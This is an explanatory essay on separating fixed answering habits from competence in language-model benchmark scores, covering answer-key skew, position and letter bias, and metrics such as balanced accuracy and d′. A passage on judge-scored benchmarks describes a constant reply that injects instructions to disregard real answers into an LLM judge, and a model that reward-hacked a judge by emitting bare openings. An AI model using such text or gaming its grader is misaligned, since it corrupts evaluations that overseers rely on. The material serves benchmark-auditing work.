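# How to tell a fixed answering strategy from competence in language model benchmark scores

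## How a fixed answering habit hides inside an accuracy score

Researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, largely by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, and the result is usually a single figure, accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Part of that share can be luck. If the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that knows nothing about the subject still gets about a quarter of the questions right, whether it spreads its guesses over the options or answers C every time.

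Researchers in psychometrics, the study of mental tests, dealt with guessing by people before anyone tested language models. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) recounts that when multiple-choice tests came into wide use, critics complained that examinees could answer correctly by guessing. Test-makers responded with a formula that subtracts the expected gain from guessing. The formula doesn't identify how an examinee guesses, and some language models guess in a very regular way.

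### From question to score

An item is a question and its answer options. The option scored as correct is the key, and the rest are distractors. The key distribution is the share of items whose key has each position or label. In a balanced key, these shares are equal.

An evaluator then has to choose a format. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model answers with a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator measures the probability the model gives each answer text as a continuation. In the hybrid format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator scores the full text of each. To score an answer, the evaluator adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives its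 tokens (words or pieces of words), then picks the answer with the highest total. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide by the number of characters. The lettered format avoids this problem because each candidate is usually a single token, and the evaluator compares four probabilities at one point in the text.

The format determines which answering habits are possible. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) points out that under cloze scoring the model never sees the other options, so their order cannot matter. A model scored this way also cannot have a habit of always answering C. This is one reason *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, calls a bare statement of a model's benchmark score generally uninterpretable.

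The evaluator can also let the model write a reply and extract the letter from it, instead of comparing probabilities. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) matches each reply against a series of text patterns, then uses a second language model to identify the chosen letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid letter, and otherwise searches backwards for a letter standing alone. Taken literally, that rule would read a reply beginning "Answer: C" as an A. Probability scoring has the same weakness. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens "A possible answer could be C", whose first token is a valid label but the wrong one.

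Such errors matter here because they look just like a preference for A in the data, and they can be large. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored the same model weights in four set-ups on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional subjects. Three set-ups gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1% because it read the letter probabilities at a point where the chat format did not reliably place the answer. Anyone who suspects a model of a fixed habit should first read a sample of its raw replies.

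In the last step, each item scores 1 if the model chose the key and 0 if it did not, and accuracy is the mean of these scores. The chosen letter is lost here unless the evaluator keeps it. The difference between a wrong answer and no answer is lost too, since both score 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises right-or-wrong grading because it rewards guessing. Adding an "I don't know" option may not help much. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, includes one, and most of the competitive models rarely pick it. Models therefore mostly guess on items they cannot answer.

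### What counts as a fallback strategy

A fallback strategy is a rule that a model uses to choose an answer when it cannot answer from knowledge. The rule does not depend on the item's content. The fallback distribution is the set of probabilities that the model then picks each position or label. For example, "always C" puts all the probability on one option. On a two-way question, "mostly yes, sometimes no" puts most of it on "yes" and the rest on "no".

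The word "fallback" comes from work on open-ended text generation. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than existed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. They sorted what the models wrote after the true facts ran out into three behaviours of increasing complexity, which were verbatim repetition, degenerate text that repeats a pattern with small changes, and hallucination, or fluent but invented facts. Models with more parameters, more training text or instruction training repeated less and hallucinated more. The trend held without the demand for 25 answers. Across the Pythia family, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as model size increased, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Within a single output, models moved in the opposite direction as their uncertainty grew, from correct facts to hallucinations and then to repetition.

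Those models are now several generations old, and the tidy progression did not last. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that severe repetition had returned in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. When one small model always took the most probable next token, it looped on 51% of its attempts at hard competition problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones. Neither group studied answer letters. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, apply the term to multiple choice, citing Ivgi and colleagues. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, use "positional fallback" to describe a model defaulting to the first few options when it is uncertain.

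Uniform random guessing is also formally a fallback, one that gives every option the same probability. It is the usual assumption about guessing, and it is harmless in one respect because it favours no answer position.

A mild preference that is always present is harder to separate from one that appears only when the model doesn't know the answer. Fei and colleagues describe each model with two sets of numbers. The first adds a constant bonus or penalty for each answer position on every item, on top of the effect of the content. The second describes which positions the model chooses when the content doesn't help it, and it counts for more as the item gets harder relative to the model's ability. The constant preference can change an answer the model half knows, while the second kind doesn't affect items the model knows well. Both can still produce the same picks on hard items, because most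 evaluators record only the most probable letter. Suppose that on every item it doesn't know, a model gives C a probability of 27% and the other letters a little over 24% each. Sampling from those probabilities would show a slight preference for C, but taking the most probable letter gives C every time.

Partial knowledge depends on content, so it falls outside the definition of a fixed strategy. In Frary's example, an examinee rules out one of four options and guesses among the other three, which raises the chance of success from a quarter to a third. Misinformation, the firm belief that a distractor is correct, also depends on content, and it pushes the success rate below chance. A run of wrong answers on C may therefore occur because several attractive distractors happened to be at C.

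### Why the habit cancels out

The effect of a fallback on accuracy takes a few lines to work out. Let *k* be the share of items the model knows, and assume it gets all of those right. On the remaining 1 − *k* it falls back. Write *f*(*i*) for the probability that it then picks option *i*, and *g*(*i*) for the share of those unknown items whose key is option *i*. Since the fallback ignores content, the pick is independent of where the key sits, and the chance that both land on option *i* is *f*(*i*) × *g*(*i*). Adding these chances over all the options, and then adding the known items, gives

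expected accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × Σ *f*(*i*) *g*(*i*)

Now balance the key. With *K* options every *g*(*i*) equals 1/*K*, which comes out of the sum and leaves the total of the *f*(*i*). Those are probabilities and add up to 1, whatever the habit. So

expected accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*K*

The result does not depend on the fallback distribution, and adding more items only makes the same number more precise. If *f* is uniform, the sum also equals 1/*K* for any key, so a model that guesses evenly scores the same on a lopsided key as on a balanced one, while a model with a fixed habit gains or loses on a lopsided key.

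Correct answers have to be evenly spread across the answer positions among the items the model does not know. An evaluator can balance the whole answer key and still find, for example, that the correct answer to the harder items is C more often than any other option. This imbalance differs from model to model, and nobody can remove it in advance.

### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, two models take a test of 400 four-option items, with the correct answer at each letter 100 times. Both can answer the same 160 items, 40 at each letter. On the other 240, Model U guesses evenly among the four letters, and Model C always answers C. The correct answer is C on 60 of those 240 items, so Model C gets 60 right by habit. Model U gets a quarter of the 240 right on average, which is also 60. Model C therefore scores 220 out of 400, or 55%, and Model U's expected score is the same.

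| Key position | Items | Right, Model U | Right, Model C | Times U picks this letter | Times C picks this letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 55 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 55 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| C | 100 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 280 |
| D | 100 | 55 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 220 | 220 | 400 | 400 |

The two models differ in everything except their total scores. Model C looks perfect on items whose key is C and weak on all the others. It picks C 280 times, and all 180 of its errors are choices of C, whereas Model U's errors are spread across the letters at about 45 each. Model C also gets exactly 220 items right on every run, while the figures for Model U are expectations, and its total on any one run would typically fall within about seven items of 220.

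The classical correction for guessing does not distinguish the two models. Frary's formula takes the number right and subtracts the number wrong divided by one less than the number of options, which gives 220 − 180/3 = 160. Rescaling accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and perfection 1, one of the options Qian and colleagues compare, gives (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40, or 160 of the 400 items. This estimate of what the two models know is correct, but it doesn't reveal the habit. The correction can also overestimate knowledge. A model that knew only 130 items but could rule out one distractor on each of the other 270 would guess 90 of them right and also score 220, so the correction would still estimate that it knew 160.

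### Real models that resemble Model C

Nobody has found a model that matches the definition perfectly, but some come close. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions. The smallest Llama 3.2 model, with about a billion parameters, answered A in 81% of its replies, and a fitted know-or-guess model estimated that 90% of its guesses were A. If the key is balanced, these figures imply that Llama knew roughly 14% of the items, and the formula then predicts about 91% accuracy where the key is A and 17% where it is not. Its measured accuracy was in fact high at A and below 25% at the other letters. It is less clear whether its preference for A is a pure fallback. Across the 24 models, the paper's main test rejected a version in which letter preferences affect only guesses and did not reject one in which they affect every answer, although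 the second version failed to reproduce other features of the data.

*CARTE* reports one model that mostly picks D, another that mostly picks C and a third that mostly picks B. The paper's option bias index is the share of a model's answers that would have to change for each letter to appear as often as it does in the key. Model C would score 45 points on that index and Model U zero. The base version of Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model without chat training, scored 38.3 points, and 11.2 with a few worked examples in the prompt. The models whose accuracy was at chance kept most of their bias when given examples.

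These models are weak, which matters because a fallback only operates on items a model doesn't know. A system with a perfect score, like the one in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leaves almost no room for one. Stronger systems can still favor a particular letter on material they find hard. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) built a question-answering system on a recent Claude model. Its score of 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions looked unremarkable, but it chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22. When Chauhan re-asked each question with the options in other orders and took a majority vote, accuracy rose to 92%.

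That case also shows that letter counts can easily mislead. At least 16 of the 50 correct answers must have been D, because 20 answers were still D after the vote and only four answers were wrong. Much of the apparent excess of D answers, which Chauhan found by assuming a nearly even key, was therefore correct. A report should give letter counts for each model separately, alongside the key's own counts. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for antibody research, follows good practice by balancing its key and reporting accuracy for each position of the correct answer. But it pools the results of nine models, so one model's habit of answering A can offset another's habit of answering D.

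### Where the two models part

If someone reorders the options so that none of the 240 unknown items has its correct answer at C, Model C drops from 55% to 40%, while Model U's score stays the same. Abbas and colleagues saw an extreme real case on a two-option test whose released version always lists the correct answer first. SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the options reversed. Cloze scoring, which removes the order, gave it 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

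A new format can lower scores in a similar way. Lee and Son asked models to find the one misspelled Korean sentence in a list, first among four sentences and then among 100, with the target placed at random. On the harder set of distractors, HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 21.2%, and 71% of its picks from the longer list were among the first 20 sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 97.3% to 71.7%, but its picks stayed spread over the list. The loss of lucky guesses cannot alone explain HyperCLOVAX-Think's drop, because moving from four options to 100 lowers accuracy from guessing by at most 25 points. The longer list also left the model unable to answer items it had known, and on those items it picked sentences near the top. With easier distractors, its picks were far less concentrated there, as one would expect if it favored early sentences only when it didn't know the answer.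 Within the harder set, though, the concentration was much the same for easy and hard targets, which looks more like a constant preference for early sentences.

When people type open questions into a chatbot, there are no letters to choose from, so both models lose their 60 lucky answers and get only the same 160 known items right. The difference returns when a person or a program asks the model to choose from a list, for instance to pick the best of four candidate replies. Model U's mistakes are then spread across the positions, while Model C's all favour the third. Model C's habit also defeats a common check for uncertainty, which is to sample several answers and treat disagreement as a warning. Asked five times about an item it does not know, Model U will usually give differing answers, but Model C will answer C every time.

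## What a rule that ignores the question can score

A model that always answered C, whatever the question, would score the share of items whose correct answer is C. On a balanced four-option test that is 25%, but on some published tests the most common correct answer accounts for a much larger share.

### Keys that reward one answer

TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, checked a multiple-choice version before running any model and found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always printed the first letter would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled each question's options, the same program would have scored 24.8%.

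More often the skew comes from the subject matter. UNFAIR-ToS asks whether clauses in terms of service are unfair in particular ways, and about 97% of the answers are no. As *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out, a model that always answers no scores 97%, even though its answers carry no information. That study balanced the classes first, which left only 76 items for each type of clause.

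Always giving the most common answer scores even higher when the metric also accepts near misses. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a Japanese test in which a model rates company replies to investors from −2 (strong refusal) to +2 (strong commitment). The correct rating is +1 on 139 of the 253 items, so always answering +1 scores 54.9%. If a rating one step away also counts as correct, the paper reports that the same strategy scores 91%, but its class counts imply 240 of 253, or 95%.

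The damage is harder to see when two models use the same fixed strategy. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed a small Qwen model until every weight in the layers they targeted took one of three values. The compressed model, Cloe, gave the most common label every time on three tests, so its scores matched that label's share to the decimal: 65.7% on CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?), 69.7% on MRPC (do these two sentences mean the same?) and 62.7% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). The uncompressed original got the same three scores, so a ratio of the two models' accuracies would suggest that compression had preserved 100% of the original's ability on all three. On WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, both models scored 36.5%, exactly what a model would get by always choosing the rarer label. Malik and colleagues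 left these tests out of their headline figure.

Favoring one letter can also lower a score. On MMLU, Cloe answered A to 13,852 of 14,042 questions and scored 22.97%, because no letter is correct much more often than the others.

Some models vary their answers and still score no higher than a constant answer would. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) tested two small models on yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction-market site, where always answering no scored 57.5%. The models' mean accuracy was between 0 and 3.6 points below that. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, the same models beat the best constant answer by 25 to 35 points, so the two-option format does not explain their low scores on Manifold.

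### Doing nothing and still passing

A benchmark for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, has no answer letters to choose from, but it can still reward one fixed behaviour. τ-bench simulates customer service, and 38% of the tasks in its airline section are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The grader passes such a task if the booking records are unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that returns nothing passes all of these impossible tasks. It therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

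Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, ran into the same problem with abstention. The study tests whether agents decline questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. It also includes questions that the displayed data do answer, and in one such set always answering "no" scored 72.5%, not the 50% a reader would expect. Before collecting the data, Aggarwal fixed a target of +42 for a truthfulness score, based on a set with a different mix of questions. On an evaluation with 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, always declining scored +50, which matches 75% right minus 25% wrong, so an agent could pass the target by declining every question.

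Benchmarks of open-ended replies usually have no answer key. A second language model, the judge, scores each reply or compares it with another, and a text that the judge scores highly whatever the question has the same effect as a skewed key. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text to every instruction. Texts containing only a request for a high rating won under 1% of comparisons. The text that worked imitated the format of the judge's prompt. It contained an instruction to disregard the real replies and a fake question with two empty replies, between which the judge chose by position. On AlpacaEval 2.0 this text won 76.8% of comparisons after adjustment for length, and 86.5% with an added prefix found by random search. The best verified real model scored 57.5%. The same method reached 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto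 and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. No model would produce such a text by accident, so these figures show how much deliberate cheating could raise a score.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later described a version that arose by itself. While a model was training on rewards from a judge, its replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write an opening such as "Solution" and stop, and the judge kept marking these replies correct. On one set of mixed questions, the bare reply "Thought process:" passed as a correct answer 73% of the time with Llama 3 70B as judge, 29% with GPT-4o, 3.4% with o1 and 0.5% with Claude 4. Judges that the researchers retrained on 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, accepted it at most 0.1% of the time. The newer judges mostly rejected this trick, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, still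 describes judges as broadly open to manipulation and reports that the choice of prompt template alone can change their robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

### Where skewed keys come from

Some answer keys are skewed because the material itself is. Most contract clauses are fair, for example, and most steps in a worked solution are correct. In multiple-choice tests, the skew can come from whoever writes the questions. *Guess where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that people writing a single question tend to put the correct answer in a middle position, and that people answering one tend to look for it there. Both groups preferred the middle to the ends by as much as 3 or 4 to 1. If a four-option test kept a ratio of 3 to 1, three quarters of the correct answers would be B or C, and always answering B would score about 37.5%.

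Professional test-makers prevent this by deliberately balancing the positions of correct answers, even excessively in the authors' view, and the middle preference almost vanishes from finished tests. Test-takers still show some of this preference. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fall in the two central positions, against 50% if errors were spread evenly. The difference is small, but it makes questions with a correct answer in a central position easier and worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones.

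Language models that write multiple-choice questions also place the correct answer unevenly. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten models to write four-option questions on school subjects. Llama models put the correct answer at A most often, Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of the models underused D, and all ten departed from an even spread by far more than chance allows. For Gemini 3 Pro, the absolute deviations of the four letters from 25% added up to 66 percentage points, so about a third of its correct answers would have to move to a different letter to make the spread even. If the excess is all in B and C, always answering the more common of the two would score at least 41%.

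Removing the option letters didn't help, because the models then put the correct answer first more often. Asking for a roughly balanced answer key did help, especially with larger models and those trained to reason, but smaller ones still did poorly. An evaluator can also shuffle the options after generation, which works whether or not the model follows instructions. Tang and colleagues did not test whether a model that tends to put the correct answer at B when writing questions also picks B when it guesses. If a model does both, it will score above chance on its own questions without knowing the answers.

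### Scores that give a constant answer no credit

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and yes is correct for 70 of them. One respondent always answers yes. A second, the even model, gets 70% of the yes items and 70% of the no items right. A third, the leaning model, answers yes much more often than the even model.

| | Always yes | Even model | Leaning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes on the 70 yes items | 70 | 49 | 66 |
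| Answers yes on the 30 no items | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% | 62% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | undefined | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Criterion, c | undefined | 0 | −1.05 |

The constant answer and the even model have the same accuracy. F1, a common score that combines the share of "yes" items found with the share of "yes" answers that are correct, ranks the constant answer higher because F1 gives no credit for correct "no" answers.

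The other measures are calculated from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of yes items on which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of no items on which it answers yes. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two kinds of item, so it equals (*H* + 1 − *F*)/2. Youden's *J* is *H* − *F*. Balanced accuracy is therefore (*J* + 1)/2, so the two measures contain the same information. For the even model, *H* is 0.70 and *F* is 0.30, which gives a *J* of 0.40 and a balanced accuracy of 70%. Always answering yes makes both rates 1, so *J* is 0.

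The same holds for any rule that ignores the item, including a random one. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, asked models to judge whether a grader's complaint about a draft was right. The complaint was right in 20 of 30 cases. A rule that accepts the complaint with probability *q*, without reading it, has an expected accuracy of (1 + *q*)/3. Its expected accuracy can therefore be anywhere from a third to two thirds, but its expected balanced accuracy is always 50%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 15.6%. A rule that ignores the items would not be expected to score that low, so the model must have been responding to them and getting them systematically wrong.

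Ordinary accuracy can be much higher than balanced accuracy. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), models judged whether reasoning steps were correct after seeing examples that were mostly correct. On one task, a Qwen model scored 84.9% in ordinary accuracy and 69.1% in balanced accuracy.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between answers and key, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected if the two were unrelated, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

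κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

The even model answers yes 58 times, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.58 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.30, or 0.532. Its kappa is (0.70 − 0.532)/0.468, or 0.36. For the constant answer, *p*<sub>e</sub> equals *p*<sub>o</sub> and kappa is 0.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa because it changes with the share of yes items even when *H* and *F* stay the same. They want a measure for choosing judges, and they argue for J because the difference a judge reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. If the models' rates of rule-breaking differ by 10 percentage points, a judge with a J of 0.6 will report a difference of 6 points, and a judge that always gives the same verdict will report none. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 replies contained a violation. One judge had an accuracy of 0.90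 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75; another had 0.85 and 0.81. Choosing by accuracy would favor the first judge, but a judge that never reported a violation would have a higher accuracy than either, at 0.917.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer gives one of the answers. The theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence for yes, which varies from item to item and is higher on average when yes is correct. The model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a readiness to answer yes. With *z* for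 the inverse of the standard normal distribution,

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The even and leaning models have the same d′, so on this theory they are equally able to tell yes from no, and the leaning model simply has a lower cut-off. J leads to a different conclusion if a model knows a share *k* of the items and otherwise answers yes with probability *f*. Then *H* is *k* + (1 − *k*)*f* and *F* is (1 − *k*)*f*, so J, which is *H* − *F*, equals *k* whatever the value of *f*. The even model would then know 40% of the items and the leaning model 24%. The table doesn't show which reading is correct. To find out, an evaluator would have to change how readily each model answers yes, for example by rewording the instructions, and see whether J or d′ stays constant.

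The formulas above assume that the evidence varies equally on both kinds of item. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three language models through 168,000 trials and found that this assumption failed for all three. A d′ from a single pair of rates is therefore approximate. For the constant answer, d′ can't be calculated directly, because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half an item to each count of yes answers and one item to each total. Because the two classes here differ in size, this gives the constant answer a d′ of 0.31, which is purely an artefact.

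The criterion, *c*, is more useful for finding habits. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) treated a refusal as the yes answer and an unsafe request as the thing to detect. They tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. The average *c* was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction for every model. Sensitivity changed less, and less consistently, averaging 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 under those that asked for evidence. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from ten models with downloadable weights. The results suggest that readiness to give one answer depends on both the model and its prompt,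 and that an evaluator who changes the prompt should measure it again.

### Errors in clinical notes

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, applied the distinction to a task where a constant answer could do harm. They gave 15 models medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese and asked whether each note contained an error. The notes came in pairs that differed by one sentence, with an error inserted in one of the two, but they showed each model only one note at a time.

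Many models mostly answered "error". Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.014. It still had one of the three highest F1 scores on one English test set. Always answering "error" on a balanced set gives an F1 of two thirds. In 178 of the study's 240 runs, F1 exceeded 0.5 while balanced accuracy was 0.6 or lower.

The preferred answer could change with the language or the prompt. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. For seven of the models, a prompt that recommended caution switched the preference from "error" to "no error" on at least one test set. Apart from these shifts, the habit resembles the human tendency to agree with survey questions whatever they ask.

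Zhang and Beheshti's main measure was the share of pairs in which a model judged both notes correctly. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged below 25%, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each note. This comparison understates what some models can do, because the measure also depends on how often a model answers "error". Always answering "error" gets no pairs right and tossing a coin gets a quarter of them, though neither rule uses the content of the notes. On matched pairs, J equals the share with both notes right minus the share with both wrong, so both rules score zero. MedGemma 27B got only 23.1% of pairs right, but its rates on single notes imply a J of about 0.17, which means it could tell the notes apart to some extent. The models with a J near zero, such as Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, are the ones whose F1 scores came almost entirely from a tendency to give the same answer regardless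 of the note.

All 15 were small or medium-sized models that a hospital could run itself. GPT-5 mini, added for comparison on one English set, got 42.3% of that set's pairs right.

### A partial fallback survives the correction

None of these corrections separates Model U from Model C. With several options, balanced accuracy is the mean of a model's accuracies for each position of the correct answer. It is 55% for both models, because Model C's perfect accuracy on questions whose answer is C makes up for its lower accuracy on the others. Kappa is also the same for both models, at 0.40. Because the key is balanced, the agreement expected by chance is 25% however a model distributes its answers, so kappa is just accuracy rescaled for chance.

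Computing J separately for each letter does not distinguish the two models either. For the letter C, Model C has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 180/300, a difference of 0.40. Model U has rates of 0.55 and 45/300, which also differ by 0.40. The other three letters give the same result, because J estimates the share of items a model can solve, which is 40% for both. These scores remove the advantage of always giving the same answer, but averaging over the letters or subtracting the false alarms also removes the evidence of a habit that affects only some items.

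The criterion for the letter C does differ, at about 0.45 for Model U and −1.4 for Model C after the correction for a hit rate of 1. But it mostly restates the difference in how often the two models picked C, and it doesn't show whether the preference applies to every item or only when the model doesn't know the answer.

A rule that varies its answer can get a perfect J of 1 while ignoring nearly all of the question. In Aggarwal's study, the word "will" appears in every unanswerable question of the main evaluation sets and in none of the answerable ones. A rule that declines only when it finds that word gets a perfect score there without any judgement about what can be known.

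### Printing the baseline

The easiest protection is to report the best constant answer's score beside every benchmark score. Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist for agent benchmarks, where the constant is an agent that does nothing. The baseline must be computed on the same items as the score, because a different mix of questions has a different baseline, as Aggarwal's failed target shows. Each metric also needs its own baseline. On the Japanese test, Chang and colleagues accept a metric only if always giving the most common answer scores at least 15% of the scale below the maximum, and a metric that counts near misses as correct fails this rule.

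The baseline should use the best constant answer, which may not be the first letter. After Shen's shuffle, always answering A would score 24.8%, but B was correct on 223 of the 817 items, so always answering B would score 27.3%. Choosing the letter from the test's own answer key gives the baseline a slight advantage. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) avoids this by using the option that was most often correct in the training data. Constant baselines do not detect clues in the wording of the options, so tests that remove the question are used for that purpose.

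Malik and colleagues use the baseline as a threshold. They credit a model with an ability only if its accuracy exceeds both chance and the score from always giving the most common label by two standard errors, and its balanced accuracy exceeds chance by the same margin. Cloe's scores on CoLA, MRPC and BoolQ fail this test. The accuracy condition can also reject a model that does distinguish the labels. On the invented test, the even model only ties with always answering yes, although its balanced accuracy of 70% is four standard errors above chance. Reporting accuracy and balanced accuracy with their baselines, 70% against 70% and 70% against 50%, shows that the model can tell yes from no but is no more accurate on this answer key than always answering yes.

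## Preferences for a position or a letter, measured by reordering the options

Changing the order of the options separates Model U from Model C even when the key is balanced. A model that knows the answer will pick the same text wherever it appears, while Model C will keep answering C regardless of the text. Reordering can also show whether a model that keeps answering C favors the third place (position bias) or the letter (label bias). Letter counts can't distinguish the two because the third option is always C in an ordinary prompt.

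### Moving the correct answer

The simplest test is to score the model with the correct answer at A on every item, then repeat the run with it at B, at C and at D. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models they tested.

| Model | Original order | Answer at A | At B | At C | At D |
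|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

llama-30B scored 14 points below gpt-3.5-turbo with the options in their original order, but three points above it when every correct answer was placed at A. The models also differed in which options they favored, and Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models from the same family trained on the same data.

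They summarized the effect with RStd, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the letters that hold the correct answer. Model C, with accuracies of 40%, 40%, 100% and 40%, has an RStd of 26 points. Model U's expected accuracies are all 55%, but with only 100 items per letter, chance alone would produce an RStd of about three points. MMLU has some 3,500 items per letter, so chance contributes less than a point there, and gpt-3.5-turbo's RStd of 5.5 reflects a real preference, though a far weaker one than Model C's.

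### Separating the letter from the place

Moving the correct answer changes both its letter and its position, so Zheng and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate them. In the first, they printed the letters out of order, for instance B, D, A, C down the page. Any letter could then appear in any position, so a preference for a position would no longer show up as a preference for a letter. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second experiment, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option, and RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias.

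That conclusion is best supported for gpt-3.5-turbo. For the models with downloadable weights, removing the letters also meant scoring each option's full text, so two things changed at once, and accuracy usually fell. Without letters, llama-30B and falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and the bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated letter preference from position preference more cleanly. They asked each question twice and counted how often the model chose a different text. The second prompt reversed only the letters, only the positions, or both relative to the texts. A model that chose purely by letter or purely by position would produce the rates in the second and third columns below. The last two columns show results for two Llama 2 chat models on Winogrande, a test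 of which of two nouns fits a blank.

| Second prompt | Pure letter habit | Pure place habit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed, texts in the same places | 100% | 0% | 4.3% | 88.7% |
| Lettered options listed in reverse, each keeping its letter | 0% | 100% | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| Texts reversed, letters in the same places | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The smaller model chose almost entirely by position and the larger one almost entirely by letter. Both scored below 50%, so neither was getting much information from the sentences. With the options in their usual order, the two models' answers would have looked alike. Only reversing the positions and letters separately shows that relabelling the options as 1 and 2 might disrupt the larger model's habit but not the smaller model's.

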